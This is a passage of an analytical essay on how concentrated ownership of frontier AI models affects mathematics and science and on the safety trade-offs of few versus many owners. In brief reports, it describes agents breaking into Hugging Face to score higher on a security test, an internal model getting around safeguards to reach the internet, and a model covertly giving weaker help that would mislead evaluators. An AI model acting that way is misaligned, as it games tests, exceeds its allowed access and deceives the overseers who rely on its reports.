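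The results that followed took much less computing. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, in 372 groups, and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version the public can pay to use. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

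If each group answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the list. If it also spent three hours on every failure, the whole project took 12,000 hours, or 32 hours per success. A university could afford that, so for most of these results OpenAI's advantage came more from having the model than from its budget for running it.

The 9% is hard to interpret because OpenAI chose the problems. A mathematician would want to know how many equally hard problems the model had failed to solve. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* similarly argues that impressive AI results in mathematics are hard to judge without a fixed list of problems to count them against. Problems set by outsiders are a fairer test. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems from mathematicians' own work, and it probably solved at least five, according to eWeek's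 *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

OpenAI began training its October model on 28 August, and by 21 September the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI published the proofs only on 6 October, so for 15 days mathematicians knew the problems had been solved but not which ones they were. A student halfway through a proof had reason to stop, and others may have spent those two weeks on a problem the model had already solved. Nobody has measured this loss. It came from private control, since outsiders couldn't run the model to find out which problems it had solved, but ten companies with ten private models could cause a larger loss unless they all published promptly.

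Owners of the strongest models can also be first to build on their own results. In one of the October manuscripts, OpenAI gave a faster method for multiplying two grids of numbers. The work grows roughly as $n^{\omega}$ for grids of size $n$, and the method showed that $\omega$ is at most 9/4. Seven weeks later OpenAI proved that $\omega$ can't be lower, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted on his blog. The October paper was public, so anyone could have tried to prove this. OpenAI's being first fits the idea that the owner of the best model has a head start on follow-on work, although nobody knows who else was trying.

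For everyone else, the first obstacle was reading the papers. The day after the October release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Shtetl-Optimized* that apparently almost none of the proofs had been understood by a human yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards one of the theorems but could not read its proof without AI help. She got some of the missing statements by asking Astra, which the public can use. Rented models may therefore be good enough to help people catch up with unreleased ones, at least where the owner publishes full proofs.

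### Two proofs on one day

On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP ≠ VNP, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since the late 1970s. The theorem is that no method can calculate the permanent of a square grid of numbers with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size. The permanent has the same formula as the determinant, but without the minus signs. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that the two papers came out about four hours apart, share some ideas and differ at key steps.

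Several teams rebuilt AlphaFold 3 at once, and two companies can similarly spend computing power on the same theorem. Whether this is wasteful depends on how different the attempts are. If each company has a 50% chance of solving a problem and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. If they always succeed or fail together, it stays at 50%.

In this case the second proof added little. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two methods look similar, though he stressed how little he understood so far. Anthropic's paper proves that the number of steps needed grows at least as fast as $\exp(c\log^{4/3} n)$ for some constant $c$, which is a stronger result than OpenAI's bound of $\exp(c\log^{5/4} n)$. Both companies also supplied versions that a computer can check, so mathematicians had less need of an independent proof to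 reassure them that the first was right.

Rivalry also speeds up publication. AT&T could keep its answering machine secret because nobody else was about to release one. Today, a company that holds back a proof risks losing the credit to a rival, and OpenAI may have hurried its paper out after seeing Anthropic's. But rivalry can make researchers more secretive about unfinished work. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, researchers at New York University and Anthropic alleged that OpenAI had taken advantage of leaked research details, Tech Times UK reported. Even if the allegation is wrong, mathematicians who fear such leaks have reason to discuss unfinished ideas with fewer people.

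### What everyone else does with rented models

On the same day as the two proofs, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a solution to another problem that had been open for decades. They found a method for connecting all the points of a network at the lowest total cost. Its running time grows only in proportion to the network's size, and it makes no random choices. They say GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas, and they then checked and simplified the proof. Astra is a public model, so three academics could do with a rented model something comparable to what companies had been doing internally.

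Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, looked for signs of such work across the sciences in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* He used arXiv, the website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. Instead of trying to detect text written by AI, which is unreliable, he counted papers. His model of the number of papers $N$ in a month $t$ is, in simplified form,

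$$\ln N(t) = a + bt + s_{\text{month}} + w\ln W(t) + \epsilon(t)$$

Here $b$ is the steady growth rate, $s$ is the usual rise or fall for that month of the year, $W$ is the number of weekdays in the month, $w$ is how strongly the count responds to $W$, and $\epsilon$ is what the other terms don't explain. Contaldi fitted the model to each field from January 2022 to November 2025 and then averaged $\epsilon$ over the next ten months. He removed every paper also listed under computer science so that the boom in research about AI couldn't distort the other fields.

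| Field | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 | Excess over trend since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6% | 44% | 27% |
| Statistics | 15% | 38% | 26% |
| Quantum physics | 13% | 34% | 18% |
| Condensed matter physics | 9% | 17% | 12% |
| Astrophysics | 12% | 14% | 9% |
| Quantitative biology | 20% | −3% | −12% |

The growth columns compare January to September with the same months a year earlier. The increase is largest where people can do all the research at a desk. It began two to four months after companies released models that could carry out long tasks on their own, whereas ChatGPT's release in 2022 did not visibly change the number of papers outside computer science.

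Contaldi's data suggest that the growth does not come mainly from a few people flooding arXiv with machine-written papers, though arXiv partly blamed such people when it limited each submitter to two new papers a month from October. Mathematics papers rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026, while the number of different authors rose from 8,267 to 13,536. Contaldi attributes 67% of the growth to more authors, 18% to more papers per author and 15% to smaller teams. The number of papers did not visibly fall in the first three weeks of the new limit.

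It is harder to rule out that people are publishing more papers without discovering more. Single-author papers in mathematics rose by 70%, so researchers may be using AI where they once needed a colleague, and two people who would have written one paper together may now each write their own. Some may also be finishing old projects, in which case the growth will slow when those run out. Contaldi doesn't assess the papers' quality, and he accepts that an unrelated change in the formal sciences in early 2026 would produce the same pattern, although he knows of none.

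The comparison within particle physics does not clearly support the explanation that AI helps most with desk work. Theorists' papers grew by 22% in 2026, up from 4% the year before, while growth among experimenters slowed from 14% to 11%, which fits that explanation. But both groups are about 15% above their own earlier trends, and the experimenters' trend is too noisy to trust. A survey that Contaldi cites also found that mathematicians had adopted a popular AI coding agent less than other scientists. He suggests that the effect of AI depends on how well the tools do a field's central task, not on how many people use one product.

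If AI did cause most of the increase, thousands of researchers gained from models that only a few companies own. Unlike DuPont's licence for engineered mice, a chatbot subscription has no reporting requirements and gives the seller no claim on later discoveries. The study can't show whether growth would have been faster if more companies owned the models, because it doesn't record which models people used.

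In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI, the group of mathematicians who advised OpenAI on publication, asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. OpenAI refused, saying that such tests help it build better tools for scientists. Capucci (2026), summarising the group's advice on social media, wrote that the alternative was to give all mathematicians equitable access to the frontier models.

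If each of September's 13,536 mathematics authors had given the October model one problem, and it had solved the same 9% as on OpenAI's list, they would have had about 1,260 results, more than three times OpenAI's 372. This is a rough estimate, and the true figure could be far lower if OpenAI's list held the problems that best suited the model. But the mathematicians would also have brought different problems, including many that nobody at OpenAI has heard of, just as the newcomers to DuPont's mice brought new questions.

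### More papers on fewer topics

The best-known evidence on variety comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, *Nature*, 2026). Hao et al. used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers had used AI methods. The model scored 0.875 against papers experts labelled by hand, on a scale where 1 means no missed papers and no false alarms.

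Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Across science as a whole, however, adopting AI was associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics studied and a 22% fall in how much scientists engaged with one another's work. Hao and colleagues think AI draws people towards subjects that already have plenty of data, where AI methods work best.

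The figures for individuals probably overstate how much AI helps a scientist's career, because ambitious and well-funded scientists are likely to adopt new tools first. The fall in the range of research is small, but it is more worrying because the number of papers was growing at the same time.

Hao and colleagues measured the use of AI, not its ownership. Their data cover several eras of AI, including years when scientists mostly trained small models themselves or used free software, and nobody controlled access to those tools. If AI leads scientists to subjects that are rich in data, breaking up OpenAI or giving away its models would not stop the narrowing of research, and cheaper access could speed it up. A grant for collecting data on a neglected subject would address the cause more directly.

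The arXiv data show no such narrowing within mathematics. Between the two Septembers, the number of papers rose in each of the fourteen largest branches, by factors of 1.6 to 2.9. These branches are very broad, though, so the range of topics within each could still have shrunk.

### When everyone has the same adviser

Concentrated control could also narrow research if many people take advice from one model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses this problem for decisions such as hiring. It proves that when several employers switch to the same algorithm for ranking applicants, their decisions can become worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any employer's own judgement.

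The same can happen with research ideas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups are looking for a new antibiotic and each can test one idea. A group that trusts its own judgement picks a good idea 20% of the time, while one that takes an AI model's top suggestion does so 30% of the time.

| How the ten groups choose | Chance for each group | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
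| Each uses its own judgement | 20% | 89% |
| All follow one model | 30% | 30% |
| Two groups follow each of five unrelated models | 30% | 83% |
| Two groups follow each of five models that always agree | 30% | 30% |

Each group does better by asking the model, but when they all ask the same one, they test the same idea. Five models restore most of the lost variety in the third row but none in the fourth, because having several owners helps only if their models give different advice.

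Competition for credit gives researchers some protection against this crowding. Suppose the groups that find the antibiotic share the credit. A group that follows the model along with the other nine can expect 3% of the credit (a tenth of 30%), while one that goes its own way can expect about 15%, since it will usually have a success to itself. A group that knows the others are asking the same model therefore has good reason to try something else. Mathematicians at a Harvard meeting in October recommended giving less credit for being first to prove something when an AI tool could have done it with little work. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) explains this as a way to value human understanding, but the change could also weaken researchers' incentive to avoid the crowd.

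A single owner could in principle spread research across more ideas than five owners could, because it can see what all ten groups are asking and could give each a different idea from its list. There is no sign that any company does this, and groups given the lower-ranked ideas might object.

There is little evidence on whether models from different companies approach problems in similar ways. In the two VP ≠ VNP proofs, unreleased models from rival companies reached the same theorem by similar methods on the same day, but mathematicians had studied the problem for decades and both models would have learned from the same literature. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on tests and in judging job applications. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the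 time. If they had guessed at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies.

So having more owners would probably make the advice somewhat more varied, but by less than the number of owners suggests. Wrong answers on a test are also a poor stand-in for suggestions about what to study next. Researchers could measure the variety of those suggestions directly by asking several companies' models for new ideas in one field and seeing how often the lists overlap.

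Control over how people can modify a model may matter more than the number of owners. A laboratory that downloads an open-weight model can retrain it on unpublished data, and the model's advice will then differ from what everyone else gets. Customers of a closed model can change its instructions and supply their own documents, but can retrain it only in ways the owner permits.

### Results that nobody can repeat

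Scientists check one another's findings by repeating the work, which they can't do if the model behind it has changed or no longer exists. How much this matters depends on what the model did. OpenAI's model wrote proofs, and anyone can check a proof without the model that found it. Claude Opus 5.5 retrieved the data for Contaldi's study, did the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours, but the counts are public, so another researcher can redo the calculations without the model.

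When researchers use a model to measure something, an unannounced update can change their results. Suppose a researcher uses a rented model to identify which of 10,000 medical papers report a harmful side effect, and the true share is 10%. The model finds nine in ten of these papers and wrongly flags 2% of the others, so she reports 10.8% (9% + 1.8%). The owner then updates the model without telling her, and the new version still finds nine in ten but wrongly flags 5% of the others. A colleague who repeats the study a year later gets 13.5% (9% + 4.5%) and might conclude that drugs have become more dangerous.

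If the owner had withdrawn the old model openly, the colleague would at least have known that the comparison was unreliable. Because an older model handles Claude Fable 5's blocked requests, a study that names only Fable 5 may contain answers from both.

AGMAI asks companies to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for each result. OpenAI went part of the way, publishing summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, estimates of the computing used and figures on how many problems it had tried. This helps readers judge the work, but outsiders still can't test the 9% success rate because only OpenAI can run the model. That hardly matters for a theorem, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know how good AI has become at mathematics.

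Anthropic has committed to keeping its models' weights for as long as the company exists, according to *AI 141 Give Us the Money*. Researchers could therefore repeat an old experiment if Anthropic agrees to run the old model. Keeping each version available and unchanged until a set date would be a firmer solution, because a laboratory could finish its study and reviewers could check it.

Having more owners wouldn't keep old models available to researchers, since a small supplier also has reason to stop running them and is more likely to go out of business. Researchers lose access because they rent the models. A scientist who stores a copy of an open-weight model and its settings can run the same model ten years later, however many companies make such models. The open model may be weaker, so some laboratories could sensibly use the strongest rented model to look for an effect and an open one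 to measure it.

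## Is research with AI safer when few companies control the models?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can keep using it, whether for scientific research or to attack a hospital's computers. A company that keeps the model on its own machines can check who uses it, block some requests and withdraw it if it proves dangerous. People who favour few owners add that companies with fewer rivals have less reason to rush. Critics answer that when few companies control the models, outsiders check them less, one company's mistake affects more people, and owners can cite safety to justify holding back competitors.

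### Two kinds of harm

People disagree partly because they have different harms in mind. As a made-up example, suppose 1,000 laboratories use AI and each model has a 2% chance per year of a serious flaw that its maker misses.

| | One owner | Five owners with 200 laboratories each |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories with a flawed model in an average year | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that all 1,000 have one at once | 2% | Almost zero |
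| Chance that at least one flawed model is in use | 2% | 9.6% |

If the flaw spoils the work of the laboratories that use the model, five owners are safer, because the other laboratories can carry on and may notice the problem. If one flawed model can hurt everybody, for example by helping someone make a dangerous virus, the last row matters most and one owner is safer. To be as safe as one owner, five owners would each have to cut their chance of a flaw to about 0.4%. Both comparisons assume that the five models fail independently, which is doubtful because rival models make similar mistakes.

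The table is also based on the assumption that an owner takes the same care however many rivals it has, but the main argument for few owners is that an owner would take more care if it had fewer rivals.

### How a race wears down precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

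A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e=0$ the teams don't mind who wins, and at $e=1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All $n$ teams then choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of a rival is worth $se$ to it. But it also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

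$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en} \quad \text{and the risk of disaster is} \quad 1 - \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If $\mu$ is at least $en$, the teams take full precautions and the risk is zero. A team with no rivals has no reason to cut precautions.

The table gives some results from this formula and two others that Armstrong and colleagues derive. When $\mu=1$, dropping all precautions speeds a team up by the full gap in speed between the weakest and strongest possible teams. When $\mu=10$, it speeds the team up by a tenth of the gap.

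| | Risk with 2 teams | Risk with 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu=1$, $e=1$, nobody knows any team's capability | 50% | 80% |
| $\mu=1$, $e=0.5$, nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| $\mu=10$, $e=1$, each team knows only its own | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| $\mu=10$, $e=1$, every team knows everyone's | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more risk, except in the third row. When each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams.

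AI developers in 2026 are probably closest to the last row, since public tests show roughly where each of them stands, although unreleased models make this less certain. In that case the leader sets its safety at $\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the second team, so a larger lead lets it take more care.

Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with a single prize, and they leave out laws, customers and any chance to learn from small accidents. The real market has a new leader every few months, and nobody knows how much precautions slow development, so the percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts. The direction of the effect is more believable, but it isn't only an argument for having few owners. With $\mu=1$ and no information, five teams whose enmity falls to 0.2 take no risk. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and making agreements as well as merging teams.

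### Newcomers with less to lose

A small company might take less care than a large one even without a race, because fewer people are watching it. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, studied what this does to competition. In their model, a company trains on some data that teaches the most useful answer and some that teaches the safest answer, and the two differ. If a share $\alpha$ of the data teaches usefulness, then even with unlimited data the company's answers fall short of the most useful ones by

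$$(1-\alpha)^2 d$$

where $d$ measures how far apart the two kinds of answer are. Suppose scrutiny forces an established company to keep $\alpha$ at 0.7, while a newcomer can get away with 0.9. The established company's shortfall never drops below $0.09d$, while the newcomer's can fall towards $0.01d$. The newcomer can therefore overtake a company with endless data by using a limited amount of its own.

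Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that newcomers face less scrutiny partly because governments often aim their rules at models trained with the most resources. Watching the leaders more closely makes the market easier to enter, but newcomers get in by being less safe, which the researchers call a "race to the bottom for safety". Holding everyone to similar standards removes that advantage and makes entry harder. With settings based on language models, halving the difference between the leader's and the newcomer's standards multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about 8, and by 15 or more once the standards are close.

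The theoretical model contains no data on real companies, and its users always choose the most useful AI model. A hospital buying a note-taking tool also cares about dangerous mistakes, so a careless newcomer might sell less there than the theory implies.

Korinek and Vipra see danger in both competition and concentration. Competitors in a race may spend less on safety research, as they had already warned in their Brookings paper. If AI became dangerous enough, they argue, governments would have to give up some competition to prevent greater harm, and releasing the strongest models openly would no longer be feasible. But they also warn that a few owners of very advanced AI would gain social and political power far beyond their market, and they regard competition as a check on that power. They don't say how dangerous AI would have to be before the risks of competition outweighed those of concentration.

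### Keeping Mythos to selected partners

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is a clear recent case of an owner choosing its users for safety reasons. The model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. In April 2026, Anthropic limited it to defensive security work by companies such as Apple, Cisco and CrowdStrike, plus about 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic argued that such abilities would soon spread to people who wouldn't use them carefully, so defenders needed a head start. It promised up to $100 million in free use.

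By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company invited about 150 more organisations. A week later it publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, ending the partners' head start after nine weeks.

The 10,000 flaws are the company's own count, and finding a flaw doesn't fix it. Nobody knows how many the public would have found with an open release, or how many attackers would have found first. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the caution may be justified but has elements of a publicity stunt. It notes that OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of disinformation, and that people later welcomed much stronger models. The comparison is a little unfair, since an attacker can use a software flaw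 the day it is found, but it is a good reason to ask for evidence. The restriction also hurt some defenders, since a small firm that holds patients' records had as much to protect as a bank but less chance of being a partner.

Lambert, who researches open models, expects organisations everywhere to have models this capable in the coming years. He concludes in *Welcome to the AGI era of AI governance* (2026) that the world's infrastructure has to be ready for them. Anthropic bases its own argument on much the same forecast. If that forecast is right, a restriction only delays wider access, and only while no other company sells an equally good model. A single leading company can decide to wait, but if ten companies were equally advanced, all ten would have to wait.

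### Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic's next restriction was harder to defend because users would not see when it applied. The first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a 319-page document of safety disclosures for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, revealed that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. Requests about hacking or biology visibly went to an older model, but users asking about frontier AI development would get an answer from Fable 5 without knowing that Anthropic had weakened it.

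Anthropic gave two reasons for the limits. Recent models can speed up the development of their successors, and its terms already ban using Claude to build competing models, so the limits would avoid helping the people most willing to break those terms. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it estimated that the limits would affect 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would affect about 30% of it (0.03 ÷ 0.1). AI developers probably send more than average, so the true share may be lower, but it would still not be negligible for them.

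Goldman (2026) collected objections to the policy in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Lambert called it "anti-science, and therefore anti-progress and anti-safety". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that it strengthened the case that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, head of the research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow.

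Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Howard proposed the reverse. He said the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everybody else should have access. He reasoned that the frontier then couldn't advance, but that would hold only until a rival caught up and could use the same model to go further. Still, his criticism identifies the weak point in Anthropic's reasoning. A limit on outsiders slows only them, but if the danger is that AI speeds up its own development, that is most likely to happen at the company with the best model.

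In 2024, Korinek and Vipra described a loop in which a laboratory with better internal models builds the next one faster and pulls further ahead. One of their proposed remedies was to give outsiders quick access to the leaders' best tools, subject to safety. Fable 5's limits instead restricted outsiders' access for this one kind of work.

Anthropic apologised within two days and made the limits visible without dropping them. Flagged requests now go openly to Claude Opus 4.8. The company's developer account said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quoted that explanation and said he would rather Anthropic dropped these refusals entirely. In *Claude Fable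 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz called it legitimate for a company to keep its best model from helping rivals build theirs, but called the secrecy a serious mistake.

The secrecy could also have directly damaged safety research. A model's ability to build other AI systems is one of the main things to know about its dangers. An outside evaluator measuring this ability in Fable 5 would have tested the weakened version and reported that the model was less capable than it really was.

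Critics could get the policy changed only because Anthropic had published it. Otherwise, outsiders would have had to notice the weak answers themselves. The company could also lose customers to competitors and had just filed to go public, so it had reasons to listen that a sole supplier might not have.

### A six-week delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its makers intend) and better protect its weights from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

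OpenAI also stopped training in 2026, but after things had gone wrong. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had to pause when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to score higher on a security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reported that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around safeguards and reached the internet. So companies in a close race do sometimes slow down, which we would not expect from the simple race model.

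The delays may not slow AI much, though, because Anthropic's researchers keep working with the models they already have and only one stage of one project waits. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

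Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones, which is a small step towards Howard's idea. Lifland's group calculates that the wait, if kept up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figure is not independent support. All these numbers depend on assumptions about future AI research that nobody can test yet.

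They are also little help in judging whether the delay achieved what Anthropic wanted. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model without the owner's filters or user checks, so six weeks of better security could matter a lot even if the dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same day. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the security improved. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was just the normal gap between two training runs.

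Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. This is the last case in the race model, where the leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. A company with a two-year lead could wait much longer, which is the best argument for having few owners. But it would need that lead over every developer, including those abroad. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, longer than the American lead over China, so even a single American company would probably need an international agreement.

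An agreement among companies has a similar problem. Each may prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Three companies can reach such an agreement more easily than thirty, but they can't verify it without letting someone inspect their work.

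Rivalry can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. Those companies almost always took more interest in the practice afterwards. This "Race to the Top" requires companies to compete for recruits, so it would not work with a single employer. Amodei offers no measurements, and admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but thinks that even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate. If so, copying them doesn't help enough.

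### What outside researchers need

Ordinary paid access isn't enough to check a model's safety, as Fable 5's hidden limits showed. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier company give independent evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so they can judge its precautions and check that they work as described. Anthropic has begun to do this voluntarily, and Lifland's group supports making it compulsory. A legal right would protect evaluators better than a voluntary arrangement, because a company can withdraw access it gave by invitation after an unwelcome report.

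Researchers outside the company need protection too. Someone who tests whether a model will explain how to make a weapon sends the same requests as someone who wants the weapon. The owner may not be able to tell the two apart, and it can suspend accounts that break its usage policy. A careful researcher may therefore avoid the tests that matter most. An owner could promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith and report their findings privately first, and a law could require this promise. If five companies control the models, a researcher banned by one can still study the other four, but a ban from a sole owner could end her work in the field.

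Scientists have to inspect and change a model's weights to study how it reaches an answer or whether an unwanted behavior survives retraining. They can do this freely only with open-weight models.

Releasing a model's weights creates two risks that no licence can remove. The first is that people can strip out the safeguards. Filters like those on Fable 5 run beside the model on Anthropic's computers, and anyone running their own copy of an open model can leave such filters out. An open model may be trained to refuse dangerous requests, but users can retrain it to comply. The second is that nobody can withdraw an open model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on the government's order. A developer that discovers a danger a month after release can only publish a warning.

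The harm from releasing a model's weights depends on what the model can do. Releasing one that writes clinical notes about as well as dozens of others does little harm, and the gain for safety research is probably larger. The harm could be very large for a model that finds thousands of serious software flaws. Scientists could get much of what they need by studying such a model's weights on secure computers run by its owner or a public laboratory, without anyone releasing a copy.

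### Few owners or good rules

A company can check users, block requests and withdraw a model only if it runs the model itself, but ten companies could each do this. With more companies, though, a person refused by one can try the next. If each company wrongly accepts 5% of malicious applicants and their mistakes are independent, a malicious applicant who tries three companies gets in 14% of the time, and one who tries ten gets in 40% of the time. Companies could remove most of that increase by sharing the names of people they refuse, but an honest researcher refused by mistake would then lose access everywhere.

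Rules alone can secure risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators with inside access, protection for researchers and visible limits, whether there are three companies or thirty. The rules should cover newcomers that build equally dangerous models, or the gap that Jagadeesan and colleagues describe will favor careless newcomers. Such rules cost money, so they will probably keep some small developers away from the frontier. They should therefore depend on what a model can do and not apply to every model.

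Having only a few companies control the models has two safety advantages. It makes pausing easier, because a company with a long lead can pause without anyone else's agreement, and a few companies can agree to pause together more easily than many can. It also reduces the risk of theft, since each additional company with a dangerous model gives thieves another set of weights to steal. Both advantages concern the few strongest models, so they don't justify letting the same companies control the weaker models that most start-ups and scientists could build on.
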